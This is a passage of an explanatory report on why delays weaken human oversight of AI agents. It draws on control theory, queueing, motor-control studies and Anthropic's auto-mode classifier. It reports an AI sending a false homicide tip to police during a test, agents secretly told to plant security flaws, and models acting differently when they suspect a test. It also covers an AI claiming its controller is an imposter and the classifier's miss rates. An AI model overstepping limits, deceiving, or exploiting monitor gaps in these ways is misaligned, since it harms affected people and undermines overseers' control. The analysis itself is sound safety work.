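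The researchers assumed this rule about people and did not measure it. It shows how a delay can be unbounded even when there is enough time and staff. An overseer could avoid this failure by comparing the agent's position with where it should be, instead of reacting only to recent changes.

Zhu and colleagues expect delays to lengthen as a system improves, because people come to trust it. Passi and Singh likewise argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. Better agents may therefore make fewer errors, but people may take longer to correct each one.

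Late interventions are also less useful for training. When Zhu and colleagues used the takeovers to teach the driving system, delayed ones worked less well overall than prompt ones. A supervisor who brakes just before hitting a tree teaches the system to avoid trees but not to stay on the road.

Organizations can hesitate too. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know they should restrict an AI system or take it offline but are unwilling to. A company may depend on the system for revenue, or an essential service may stop without it. Managers who have staked their reputations on a project may be slow to admit it has a serious problem. This part of the delay could be longest for the most important systems, because shutting them down would cause the most disruption.

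### Carrying out the correction

The delay continues after someone decides on a correction, until the correction takes effect. Barrett and colleagues note that commands to an AI system and reports from it usually travel over computer networks, where congestion and transmission errors can delay them. If the correction is a software update, a team may have to work on it together.

The agent could also obstruct the correction. A system normally checks that the sender of a command has the authority to give it before obeying. Barrett and colleagues consider an AI that manipulates this check by claiming that its legitimate controller is an imposter. Against such an adversary, no fixed delay is short enough in itself, because the overseer has to observe, decide and act faster than the AI can respond.

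The analysis identifies possible causes of delay but gives no timings. The delay probably varies greatly with the kind of correction. A person may be able to pause an agent with one click, but need days to repair a database it has corrupted. An overseer who measures only the time it takes to pause the agent will underestimate the delay.

The delay may also change over time. Barrett and colleagues point out that organizations often become complacent when nothing has gone wrong for a while, and that controllers' understanding of a system can become outdated. The response time a company measures in a drill may no longer hold a year later.

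### A case that took 81 days

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an Anthropic test, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports. The company told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

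| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | July 18 to September 28 | 72 days |
| Everything from detection to telling the police | September 28 to October 7 | 9 days |
| Total | July 18 to October 7 | 81 days |

The police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Almost nine tenths of that time passed before anyone at the company knew about the incident, so faster decisions after that could have saved at most nine days. The evidence was in the logs, but the company could not find it until a person read them or a program searched them.

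The police did not notice the tip either, because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. More than two months before anyone knew about the error, this automatic filter had stopped the tip from misleading an investigation.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar incidents as having minimal real-world impact. Anthropic now uses an automatic classifier that can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It might not have caught the false tip, because the model in the Philadelphia test was supposed to be using the web.

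One incident cannot show how common such long delays are. But the average delay across known incidents is probably too low, because it leaves out errors that nobody ever finds.

### How a queue removes the bound

A reviewer can also fall behind without making any mistakes. Suppose one reviewer takes five minutes per request on average, and so can handle 12 an hour. Requests arrive at random, and some take longer to review than others. In the standard mathematical model of such a queue, if r requests arrive per hour, the average time from a request's arrival to the end of its review is

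1 / (12 − r) hours

The chance that a request takes longer than t hours is e^(−(12 − r)·t).

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average delay | One request in 100 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 4.6 hours |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 12 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

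At 11 requests an hour, a review still takes five minutes on average, but each request waits an average of 55 minutes before its review starts. The reviewer can't recover time lost in quiet spells, and with so little spare capacity, a backlog takes a long time to clear.

When more than 12 requests arrive an hour, the reviewer keeps falling further behind. At 15 an hour, the backlog grows by three requests every hour. After eight hours, about 24 requests are waiting, and the next one will wait two hours.

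The delay has no upper limit, even when the average is stable. At six requests an hour, the average delay is 10 minutes, but about one request in 400 takes more than an hour, and a few take much longer. Designing a controller for a fixed delay requires a maximum, so knowing the average is not enough.

When a reviewer is nearly always busy, small changes in review time have a large effect on the delay. With 11 requests an hour, cutting the average review from five minutes to four reduces the average delay from an hour to 15 minutes, while lengthening it to five and a half minutes makes the backlog grow without limit. Adding a second reviewer who shares the queue brings the average delay down to about six minutes. An organization that keeps its reviewers fully occupied to save money will therefore make corrections very late. Reviewers can also clear a backlog by approving requests without reading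 them, but then they won't catch any errors.

Waits in real queues are often longer than in this model. Agents working on related tasks may all run into trouble at once, and the resulting burst of requests lengthens the wait. If reviewers work only from nine to five on weekdays, a request that arrives just after they leave on Friday also waits 64 hours before anyone sees it.

The backlog is bounded if each agent stops until it gets an answer. Ten such agents can have at most ten requests open, so even the last request in line gets an answer in about 50 minutes on average while the reviewer is at work. If the agents keep working while their requests wait, the backlog can grow without limit.

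### What a bounded delay can guarantee

If the delay has a maximum, even a slow overseer can sometimes keep average harm low. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proves this for a method that adjusts how cautious an agent must be.

In each round, the agent has several possible actions and scores each for usefulness, U. One of them is a baseline action, such as doing nothing, which the method assumes to be harmless. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also scores every action. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the baseline. The agent must take the action with the highest value of

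U − λ·Δ

Here λ is the level of caution, not the growth rate it stood for earlier. When λ is high enough, the agent always takes the baseline action. Each action causes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and once the controller learns the loss, it changes the level of caution:

new λ = old λ + η·(ℓ − α)

where α is the target for the average loss and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5 percent and η = 0.3, one fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285, and 19 harmless ones bring it back down. This is feedback control of the agent's freedom to act.

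Suppose the controller learns every loss within D rounds. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n rounds is then at most

α + (c + D + 1) / n

where c is the difference between the starting level of caution and the level that forces the baseline action, divided by η. The delay appears only in the second term, which shrinks as n grows. While news of a loss is on its way, the agent can cause more losses, but only a limited number. When the news arrives, the level of caution rises, and it can rise until the agent takes only harmless actions.

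The table shows the guaranteed maximum for a target of 5 percent, with c = 10 chosen as an example.

| Rounds | No delay | Delay of 100 rounds | Delay of 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8.7% | 42% | No guarantee |
| 1,000 | 6.1% | 16.1% | No guarantee |
| 10,000 | 5.1% | 6.1% | 15.1% |
| 100,000 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 6.0% |

The delay is harmless only if the deployment lasts much longer than the delay. In a short deployment, the guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

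Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, a coding agent produced three solutions, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models reviewed the solutions, each seeing only part of the surrounding code. With a target of 5 percent, 5.0 percent of the chosen solutions contained a planted flaw, compared with 55 percent when the agent always used its most thorough solution. The share of chosen solutions that worked also fell, from 29 percent to 14.3 percent. The controller learned about each flaw immediately, so this experiment did not test the effect of delay.

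### What the guarantee assumes

The result seems to conflict with the error floor, which rises exponentially with the delay when errors grow, because the two rest on different assumptions. In Overman and Bayati's model, no round can cause a loss greater than 1, however long an earlier error has been spreading. The agent also always has a harmless action available, whatever it has done before. Real agents can get into situations where they have no harmless action, for example after publishing a password.

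The guarantee also requires every loss to be discovered within D rounds. An overloaded review queue has no such limit, and a reviewer who checked only results would never have recorded the fruit fly shortcut as a loss. If the controller records a harmful action as harmless, it lowers caution when it should raise it. If overseers miss half of all harmful actions at random, the recorded rate can meet the controller's 5 percent target while the true rate is 10 percent. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many real settings, reliable verdicts are scarce or the judge makes mistakes.

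A low average can also include a disaster. Over 10,000 rounds with a delay of 100, the guarantee in the table allows up to 611 fully harmful actions. One that destroys a hospital's only copy of its patient records would add only 0.01 percentage points to the average.

The designer could give such a disaster the maximum loss of 1, count ordinary mistakes as tiny fractions, and set an extremely low target. The formula would still allow about D maximum losses, because the agent might repeat the same action before the controller learned of the first disaster. With a delay of 100 rounds, the guarantee cannot rule out 100 disasters. Overman and Bayati say that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and that overseers should combine it with monitoring of individual actions.

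## Can an overseer predict an agent well enough to correct it from old information?

A correction has to match the error at the time the correction takes effect, so an overseer who needs ten steps to act must predict how large an error will be ten steps after seeing it. Suppose the error grows by 10 percent a step, but the overseer believes it grows by 5 percent. An error of 1 grows to 1.10^10 = 2.59, while the overseer prepares for 1.05^10 = 1.63. The prediction is 37 percent too small, and the correction leaves an error of 0.96, almost as large as the one the overseer first saw.

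With a delay of 20 steps, the same belief makes the prediction 61 percent too small. Even after the correction, the error is 4.1, about four times its original size.

### What a wrong model costs

Suppose the overseer works in cycles. They look at the error, predict its future size, send one correction, wait for it to take effect and look again. If a is the true growth factor, b is the factor the overseer believes and d is the delay, each cycle multiplies the error by

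a^d − b^d

The error shrinks from cycle to cycle only if this number is between −1 and 1. The table shows which beliefs are accurate enough when the true growth factor is 1.10.

| Delay in steps | Believed growth factors that work |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 to 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.048 to 1.136 |
| 20 | 1.091 to 1.108 |
| 40 | 1.0994 to 1.1006 |

An overseer can bring errors under control with a delay of five steps even if they wrongly believe that the errors fade. To do the same with a delay of 40 steps, they need to know the errors' growth factor to within about 0.0006, and nobody knows an AI agent that precisely.

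Overestimating growth also does harm. An error of 1 that shrinks by 10 percent per step is about 0.35 after ten steps. An overseer who assumes it is still 1 applies a correction of that size and leaves an error of −0.65, nearly twice as large as the error that doing nothing would have left.

The brain faces the same problem, because it cannot know its own delays or the body's mechanics exactly. *Filtering Compensation for Delays and Prediction Errors during Sensorimotor Control* (Crevecoeur and Gevers, 2019) simulated eye movements with a 100 ms visual delay and arm movements with a 50 ms delay. The simulated controller projects each old reading forward to the present, allowing for the commands it has sent since. One version acts on this projection directly, while the other first uses a Kalman filter to combine it with the controller's running estimate.

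They then gave the controller a wrong value for the delay. When the assumed delay was 30 percent too short, the simulated eye overshot its target and oscillated. When it was 50 percent too long, the eye stopped short and crept toward the target. Filtering reduced the oscillations. In one arm simulation, control based on the raw projection was unstable, while the filtered version tolerated the same error in the delay. A controller that ignored the delay always became unstable.

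The filter helps because it moves the estimate only part of the way toward each projection. When Crevecoeur and Gevers increased the sensor noise, the filter gave the projections less weight and the oscillations tended to shrink. An overseer could likewise treat their own forecast as uncertain evidence and make a smaller correction than the forecast alone would justify.

### Why the best controller can be fragile

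Filtering makes a controller more tolerant of mistakes, but not by any guaranteed amount. Control engineers have known since 1978 that an LQG controller, which is optimal for the model it assumes, can fail when the real plant differs from that model by an arbitrarily small amount. The standard example has two state variables and no delay:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + disturbance

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + the same disturbance

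The controller measures only x₁, with some noise. It assumes that m, the strength of its commands, is exactly 1. Let q be the weight on errors relative to effort, and s the strength of the disturbances relative to the sensor noise. The optimal feedback gain g and the optimal filter gain h are then

g = 2 + √(4 + q)

h = 2 + √(4 + s)

The loop can be stable only if the true strength m satisfies

1 − (g + h − 4) / (2gh) < m < 1 + 1 / (gh)

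If q and s are both 60, each gain is 10 and m must lie between 0.92 and 1.01, so commands just over 1 percent more effective than expected make the loop unstable. If q and s are both 9,600, each gain is 100 and the upper limit on m falls to 1.0001.

The weakness comes from having to estimate the state. An optimal controller that measures the whole state exactly stays stable as long as its commands have more than half their expected effect. Without such measurements, engineers have to test how much error each design can tolerate. They can also design the filter for a noisier plant than they believe they have, which sacrifices some performance if their model is right but may let the design tolerate more error.

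In the example, the tolerance shrinks as the designer gives more weight to reducing error and less to limiting effort. If an overseer fine-tunes their interventions to one agent's past behavior, those interventions may likewise tolerate only a small change in how strongly the agent responds to instructions.

### What people do when they cannot predict

People reach for things successfully even when they have no good model of what might push their arm. One explanation is robust control, in which the controller prepares for the worst disturbance of a given size rather than the average one. *Reaching movements with robust or stochastic optimal control models* (Crevecoeur, 2019) provides computer models in which a robust controller had higher gains than an LQG controller, moved faster toward the target and resisted pushes more strongly.

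In both experiments in *Robust Control in Human Reaching Movements* (Crevecoeur, Scott and Cluff, 2019), people made their next reaches faster after a single unpredictable disturbance and responded more strongly to pushes from any direction. They also tensed opposing muscles at the same time (co-contraction). Unlike learning to cancel a particular force, these changes did not require a model of the force.

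People can adjust how much of this protection they use. In *The nervous system tunes sensorimotor gains when reaching in variable mechanical environments* (Maurus, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), 16 people reached 15 cm while a robot applied a random twisting force to the elbow that changed every 25 ms. Compared with reaches without the random forces, their top speed was higher and an identical test push moved the hand less far off course. In a second experiment with 28 people, doubling the spread of the random forces raised the top speed further.

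People do not always adjust their steering, however. Liu, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances*, had 22 people steer along narrow, medium and wide roads while random forces disturbed the vehicle. When the road widened, people kept steering much as they had on the narrow road, although they had more room for error.

Strong responses have drawbacks. Maurus and colleagues describe robust control as "conservative and costly". According to *Co-contraction embodies uncertainty*, tensing opposing muscles generally takes more energy than correcting errors through feedback.

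Strong responses can also make it harder to change goals. In *Reward-Dependent Selection of Feedback Gains Impacts Rapid Motor Decisions*, De Comite, Crevecoeur and Lefèvre (2022) let 20 people reach for any of three targets while a robot sometimes pushed the hand sideways. Switching to a nearer target often made sense after a push, but people who were moving more vigorously were less likely to switch. In another experiment with 19 people, a steady sideways force changed muscle activity before the push. People then switched more often in the direction their reflexes resisted less, which suggests that the strength of the response affected the decision.

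The nervous system seems to combine robust control with quick learning. In *When anticipation is not enough*, 34 people reached against forces that were either consistent or unpredictable. When the forces were unpredictable, signs of robust control were strongest early in the movement, and people adapted to the particular force later in the same movement. *Feedback Adaptation to Unpredictable Force Fields in 250 ms* likewise found that responses changed at specific moments, usually after the force peaked, rather than simply weakening throughout.

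An overseer could start with strict general limits and relax them while learning how an agent behaves. These limits already apply when the agent acts, so they don't depend on a delayed correction. Reacting more strongly to each error is different, because it works for the arm partly due to the arm's short delays. A reviewer whose corrections take an hour has a much lower safe gain, and so can't make up for a poor model of the agent by reacting more strongly.

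### Do an agent's errors grow or fade?

How well an overseer must know the agent depends on the growth factor of the agent's errors. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about this factor.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a task that needs no planning. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, every one paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model got one or more of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total.

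In the first experiment, the models got one word per turn and had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would have to be right on about 95 percent of turns to have a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on the first turn was well above that, so the models got worse as they went along.

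To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers. Accuracy at turn 100 was highest when every earlier answer was correct, and fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models handled long records better, but not records full of errors.

Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training that rewards success may make models less likely to continue a pattern, and these models' input does not include their reasoning from earlier turns. The models' written reasoning also did not refer to earlier answers.

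Even for the models that did get worse, the result does not show that errors grow exponentially. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake on each turn when it has made none before. If each mistake adds 5 percentage points to that chance on every later turn, the expected number of mistakes grows exponentially, with a growth factor of 1.05 per turn, until the chance nears its maximum. If the chance instead rises by half the share of earlier answers that are wrong, the error rate settles at 2 percent, because 1 percent plus half of 2 percent is 2 percent. Mistakes then accumulate at a steady rate. The comparison at turn 100 cannot distinguish these cases, because at any single turn the number of past mistakes is proportional to their share.

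The other study, *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), measured how far a model drifts from its goal during a conversation. It compared the probabilities the model gave to possible next words with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which always had the original goal. In one task, the models had to keep to a format and a formal tone as requests increasingly conflicted with these instructions. In another, they played customers who had a set goal while shopping or booking flights.

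The measured gap between each model and the reference fluctuated but did not keep growing. To estimate where it would settle, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t + 1) − D(t) = α + β·D(t) + noise

If β lies between −1 and 0, the growth factor 1 + β is below 1, and the gap D tends toward −α/β. Reminding the smallest Llama model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered this level from 20.4 to 17.6, although drift sometimes resumed afterward.

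This evidence that errors fade has weaknesses. A negative β can come from measurement noise alone, since a lower reading usually follows an unusually high one. The format task lasted only eight turns, too few to rule out slow growth. A growth factor of 1.02 per turn would raise the gap by just 17 percent over eight turns, but by a factor of about 20,000 over 500. Even at the start, a small model words things differently from GPT-4.1, so the gap includes differences between the models as well as drift.

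The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. An agent may keep pursuing the right goal while its past mistakes remain in its files. In the addition task, a wrong total stays wrong by the same amount until the model corrects it, even if every later addition is right. An overseer therefore needs separate growth factors for the agent's grasp of its goal, its rate of new mistakes and the damage it has already done.

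Sinha and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in more realistic work, using failed runs that other researchers had collected from three tests of agents. They judged that earlier mistakes had contributed in a similar way to about 20 percent of the failures in a test of general assistance, 33 percent in online shopping and 48 percent in simulated household tasks. These figures rest on subjective judgments about failed runs, so they do not give a growth factor either.

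Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Reasoning removed the effect of past mistakes in the addition task, so the results for models without reasoning may have little bearing on current agents, most of which reason before acting. The growth factor for long, realistic tasks is still unknown, and an overseer would do better to measure it on their own agent's work than to take it from these experiments.

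Both studies suggest corrections that take little effort. A reminder on a fixed schedule is feedforward control, so it works even if nobody has noticed any drift. Sinha and colleagues also found that a model without reasoning was more accurate when it saw only the most recent turns. This works for a running total, which needs only the last answer, but an agent doing other work may lose information it needs.

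### Does the agent stay the same?

An arm changes slowly, but an agent can change overnight if a developer replaces its underlying model or someone gives it a new tool. After such a change, the overseer still has a growth factor measured on the old system, which may not apply to the new one.

Changes also come from the agent itself. Eslami and Yu call a system autonomous if it acts without outside help under a fixed rule, and agentic if it can change that rule as it runs. They also note that a memory that grows without limit can cause drift, and that each tool can add its own delay.

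Each kind of change is known to be safe under certain conditions. A system can adapt its parameters if it does so slowly enough, switch between strategies if it stays with each one long enough on average, and rearrange its own workflow if it does so rarely and each change does limited damage. But agents do several of these things at once, so the safe limits on one depend on the others and on the delay.

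Suppose the error doubles each time the agent changes strategy, and the controller then shrinks it by 10 percent a step. The agent must wait at least seven steps between changes, or the error will grow over time. If the controller takes five steps to notice each change, and the error grows by 10 percent a step until it does, the agent must wait at least 17 steps. The five-step delay adds ten steps to the wait because the controller must also undo the growth that happened during the delay.

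Eslami and Yu's model also has a term for the ambiguity of messages in ordinary language, but they set it to zero and leave it for later work. This ambiguity could matter a great deal for human oversight, because an agent that misreads a correction may do something its overseer did not intend.

An agent may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Some recent models have remarked during evaluations that they might be in a test. This suspicion does not necessarily change a model's behavior, but if it does, the overseer's estimate may be badly wrong. For example, if errors fade by 10 percent a step in tests but grow by 5 percent a step in real use, the overseer would expect an error of 1 to shrink to 0.35 in ten steps, when it would actually grow to 1.63. Checking predictions against samples of ordinary work would reveal this difference, unless the agent also recognizes the checks.

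### When the agent adapts to its overseer

The growth factor may also depend on how the overseer responds. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, modeled a population of simple agents that can gain by breaking a rule. An institution punishes rule-breakers, but sets the level of punishment from old information about how many there are. The share of agents breaking the rule, x, changes as follows:

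dx/dt = x·(1 − x)·[G − C·p(x(t − τ))]

G is the benefit of breaking the rule, C is the cost of punishment and p is the chance of punishment, which rises as the share of rule-breakers passes a threshold. The system is in balance when the expected punishment, C·p, equals the benefit. Call the share at this point x*. A small deviation from it then behaves like an error under delayed correction, with an effective gain of

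k·G·x*·(1 − x*)·(1 − G/C)

where k measures how sharply punishment rises at the threshold. The balance is stable only if this gain is below π/(2τ), the same limit that applies to errors that merely accumulate.

For example, if k = 10, G = 1, C = 2 and half the agents break the rule at the balance point, the gain is 1.25 and the longest safe delay is 1.26 units of time. Doubling the sharpness of the response halves the longest safe delay to 0.63. With a longer delay, the system swings between periods of widespread rule-breaking and crackdowns, but the swings stay bounded.

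Itkin also simulated 240 agents on a network, with three kinds of decision-making. Agents with a fixed policy never changed their behavior in response to punishment. Reactive agents had no memory and responded only to the current level of punishment. Learning agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from experience how much reward each action brings. A "runaway" was a large swing in which the share of rule-breakers crossed a set threshold.

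| Agents | With no delay | With delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | No runaways | No runaways at any delay tested |
| Reactive | All runs stable | 96% runaways once the delay reached 8 steps |
| Learning | About 42% of runs stable | 66% runaways at a delay of 20 steps |

Reactive agents broke the rule whenever punishment was low. By the time the institution responded, they had already changed their behavior, so punishment kept arriving at the wrong time. Learning agents remembered past punishments and were slower to break the rule when punishment was low. Itkin concludes that reacting to late signals causes the instability and that learning partly protects against it. But the learning agents were often unstable even with no delay, so delay cannot be the only cause.

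Fixed-policy agents were stable because they ignored the institution. This does not make them safe, since an agent that keeps doing something harmful whatever the overseer does is also stable. The simulated agents were far simpler than language models, and nobody has shown that real agents respond to reviewers in the same way. An agent that retries a blocked action whenever recent requests have gone through would resemble the reactive kind. If real agents do behave like this, an overseer with old information should change the rules gradually instead of alternating between leniency and crackdowns.

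### What an agent can tell its overseer

Unlike an arm, an agent can describe its plan, explain why it took a step and ask what its instructions mean, which gives an overseer information that no motor controller has.

A stated plan reduces the error floor, because actions that the agent announces in advance are no longer disturbances. If the agent's plans account for three quarters of the variance that would otherwise surprise the overseer, the floor falls by three quarters. When errors grow by 10 percent a step and the delay is ten steps, the floor falls from 34 to 8.5, about the same reduction as cutting the delay to between four and five steps.

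An agent's explanations can also improve the overseer's model of it. If an agent says it deleted a file because the file looked like a duplicate, the overseer can expect it to delete other files that look like duplicates.

All of this depends on accurate reports, and an agent can be wrong about its own work without intending to deceive. In some of the failed runs that Sinha and colleagues examined, an agent misjudged its progress because it relied on its own earlier outputs. In others, an agent noticed a failure but misidentified its cause, and its next plans went wrong as a result. An overseer who relied on such an agent's account would have made the same mistake.

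Asking the agent to check itself does not reliably solve this. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each new addition, some became more accurate at first. But the extra writing filled the models' context windows sooner, and their accuracy later fell more sharply. Reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

An overseer can check how reliably an agent follows its plans by comparing them with records of what it did. If the agent followed 95 of its last 100 plans, its next plan is probably a good guide to what it will do, at least if the work is similar and the agent has no reason to mislead. That record is much weaker evidence of whether the agent's actions succeeded. To judge that, the overseer needs evidence it can get without relying on the agent, such as the files themselves or the logs of the systems the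 agent used.

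## Can fast automatic checks serve a slow overseer as reflexes serve the brain?

A slow overseer doesn't have to make every correction. When something pushes the arm, the spinal cord resists within a few hundredths of a second, while the brain works out where the arm should go. Engineers call this layered control, where several controllers with different delays and accuracies act on the same system. For an AI agent, an automatic check could be the fast layer and a person the slow one.

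### Bumps and bends

*Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of layered control that used a simplified version of mountain biking. Four people watched a winding trail scroll down a screen and turned a steering wheel to stay on it. They could see bends coming but had no warning of bumps, which a motor produced by pushing on the wheel for half a second.

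Each person rode with bumps only, with bends only, and with both. If separate layers handle bumps and bends, the error with both should equal the sum of the errors with each alone. The measured error correlated with that sum at 0.57, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two. This is modest support for separate layers, because a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and a test on four people could easily miss a real difference.

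The supplement to *Diversity enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs* gives a steering delay of about 367 ms for bumps and 1,000 ms for bends. Even the response to bumps was much slower than a spinal reflex, so voluntary reactions probably contributed to it.

The eyes are a clearer example. When the head turns, a reflex driven by the inner ear turns the eyes the other way after about 10 ms, while the eyes take about 100 ms to start following a moving object by sight. If a person waves a hand in front of their face, the hand blurs at one or two cycles per second, but if they hold the hand still and shake their head instead, it blurs only above about 20.

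### What two different layers gain

Nakahira and colleagues use the one-number plant with a growth factor of 1, so errors persist but do not grow. The controller has a delay of T steps and can transmit only R bits per step, enough to choose among 2^R sizes of correction. If no disturbance is larger than 1, the worst error under the best possible controller is

max(0, T) + 1 / (2^R − 1)

The first term comes from delay and the second from coarse corrections. With a delay of 4 steps and 1 bit per step, the worst error is 4 + 1 = 5. Increasing the rate to 3 bits per step lowers the error to 4.14, but no increase can bring it below 4. Advance warning reduces the delay by the length of the warning, so the first term disappears if the rider sees a bend early enough.

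In a second experiment, the researchers delayed the effect of the wheel, limited it to a few positions, or did both. The error with both was roughly the sum of the separate errors, as the formula predicts.

A nerve of a given thickness cannot be both fast and precise. It can contain a few thick fibers, which carry signals quickly, or many thin ones, which carry more information. The nerve from the inner ear's balance organs has about 20,000 fibers with an average diameter of 3 micrometers. The optic nerve has about a million, averaging 0.6 micrometers. The model represents this trade-off as R = λ·T, where a larger λ means a larger nerve.

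With one layer for bumps and another for bends, the worst error is

ε·[T_fast + T_i + 1 / (2^R_fast − 1)] + 1 / (2^R_slow − 1)

Here ε is the size of the bumps relative to the bends, and T_i is any delay in the fast layer outside the nerve. The slow layer adds no delay error as long as the rider sees each bend early enough. The table applies the formula to one of the paper's examples, in which bumps and bends are equally large, λ is 0.1, T_i is zero and the rider sees bends 100 steps ahead.

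| Layer for bumps | Layer for bends | Error from delay | Error from coarseness | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (4 steps, 0.4 bits) | Fast (4 steps, 0.4 bits) | 4 | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| Medium (5 steps, 0.5 bits) | Medium (5 steps, 0.5 bits) | 5 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| Slow (100 steps, 10 bits) | Slow (100 steps, 10 bits) | 100 | 0.002 | 100 |
| Fast (4 steps, 0.4 bits) | Slow (100 steps, 10 bits) | 4 | 3.1 | 7.1 |

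Combining a fast layer with a slow one gives about 27 percent less error than the medium design, which is the best design with identical layers. Allowing the layers to differ can never make the best design worse on the same budget, because the designer could still make them identical. The size of the gain depends on the numbers.

The result assumes that each layer can handle its own disturbances independently. Nakahira and colleagues note that on a real trail, bumps also shake the rider's head and make the bends harder to see, so the total error may not be the sum of the errors from bumps and bends.

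An overseer knows some things well in advance, such as what a project is for, but gets almost no warning of an agent's next action. The model suggests using a fast, crude check to handle sudden errors and leaving people to set the direction.

### An automatic check on a coding agent

Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automatic check the default instead, and by version 2.1.283 the new "auto mode" was the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

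Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that can read files and edit those in its own project without a check, because users can review those edits later. An AI classifier decides whether to allow most other actions before the agent takes them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving an action.

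The classifier has two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, and a slower stage reasons only about the actions that the filter flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

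The slower stage clears most of the false alarms. But it never examines what the filter let through, so it can't correct the filter's misses and can add its own. With just 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

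### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this classifier with human approval. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and the testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, but approving it did not run anything dangerous.

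The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic ran the classifier on the same commands. The individual cells in this table follow from the published totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

People blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change as the session went on. Fatigue explains only part of the difference between people and the classifier, since people missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

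The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they used a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. But in real use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, although they reject its plans much more often. Most of those prompts are probably safe, so the approval rate does not show how many dangerous commands people miss.

Testers also had to judge many routine prompts, so we can't infer from the result how well someone would do if they saw only a few important ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the classifier missed 11 percent of clearly dangerous commands.

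*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a smaller study, suggests the same about people. Its 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or wrong in a way that was easy to overlook. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some made only general checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it.

### Evidence from real sessions

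Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting data from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

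These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose the safety system flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

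The experiment gives stronger evidence that the classifier recognizes dangerous commands better than people clicking through prompts do. The session data come from real work but are weaker evidence that the classifier caused the difference.

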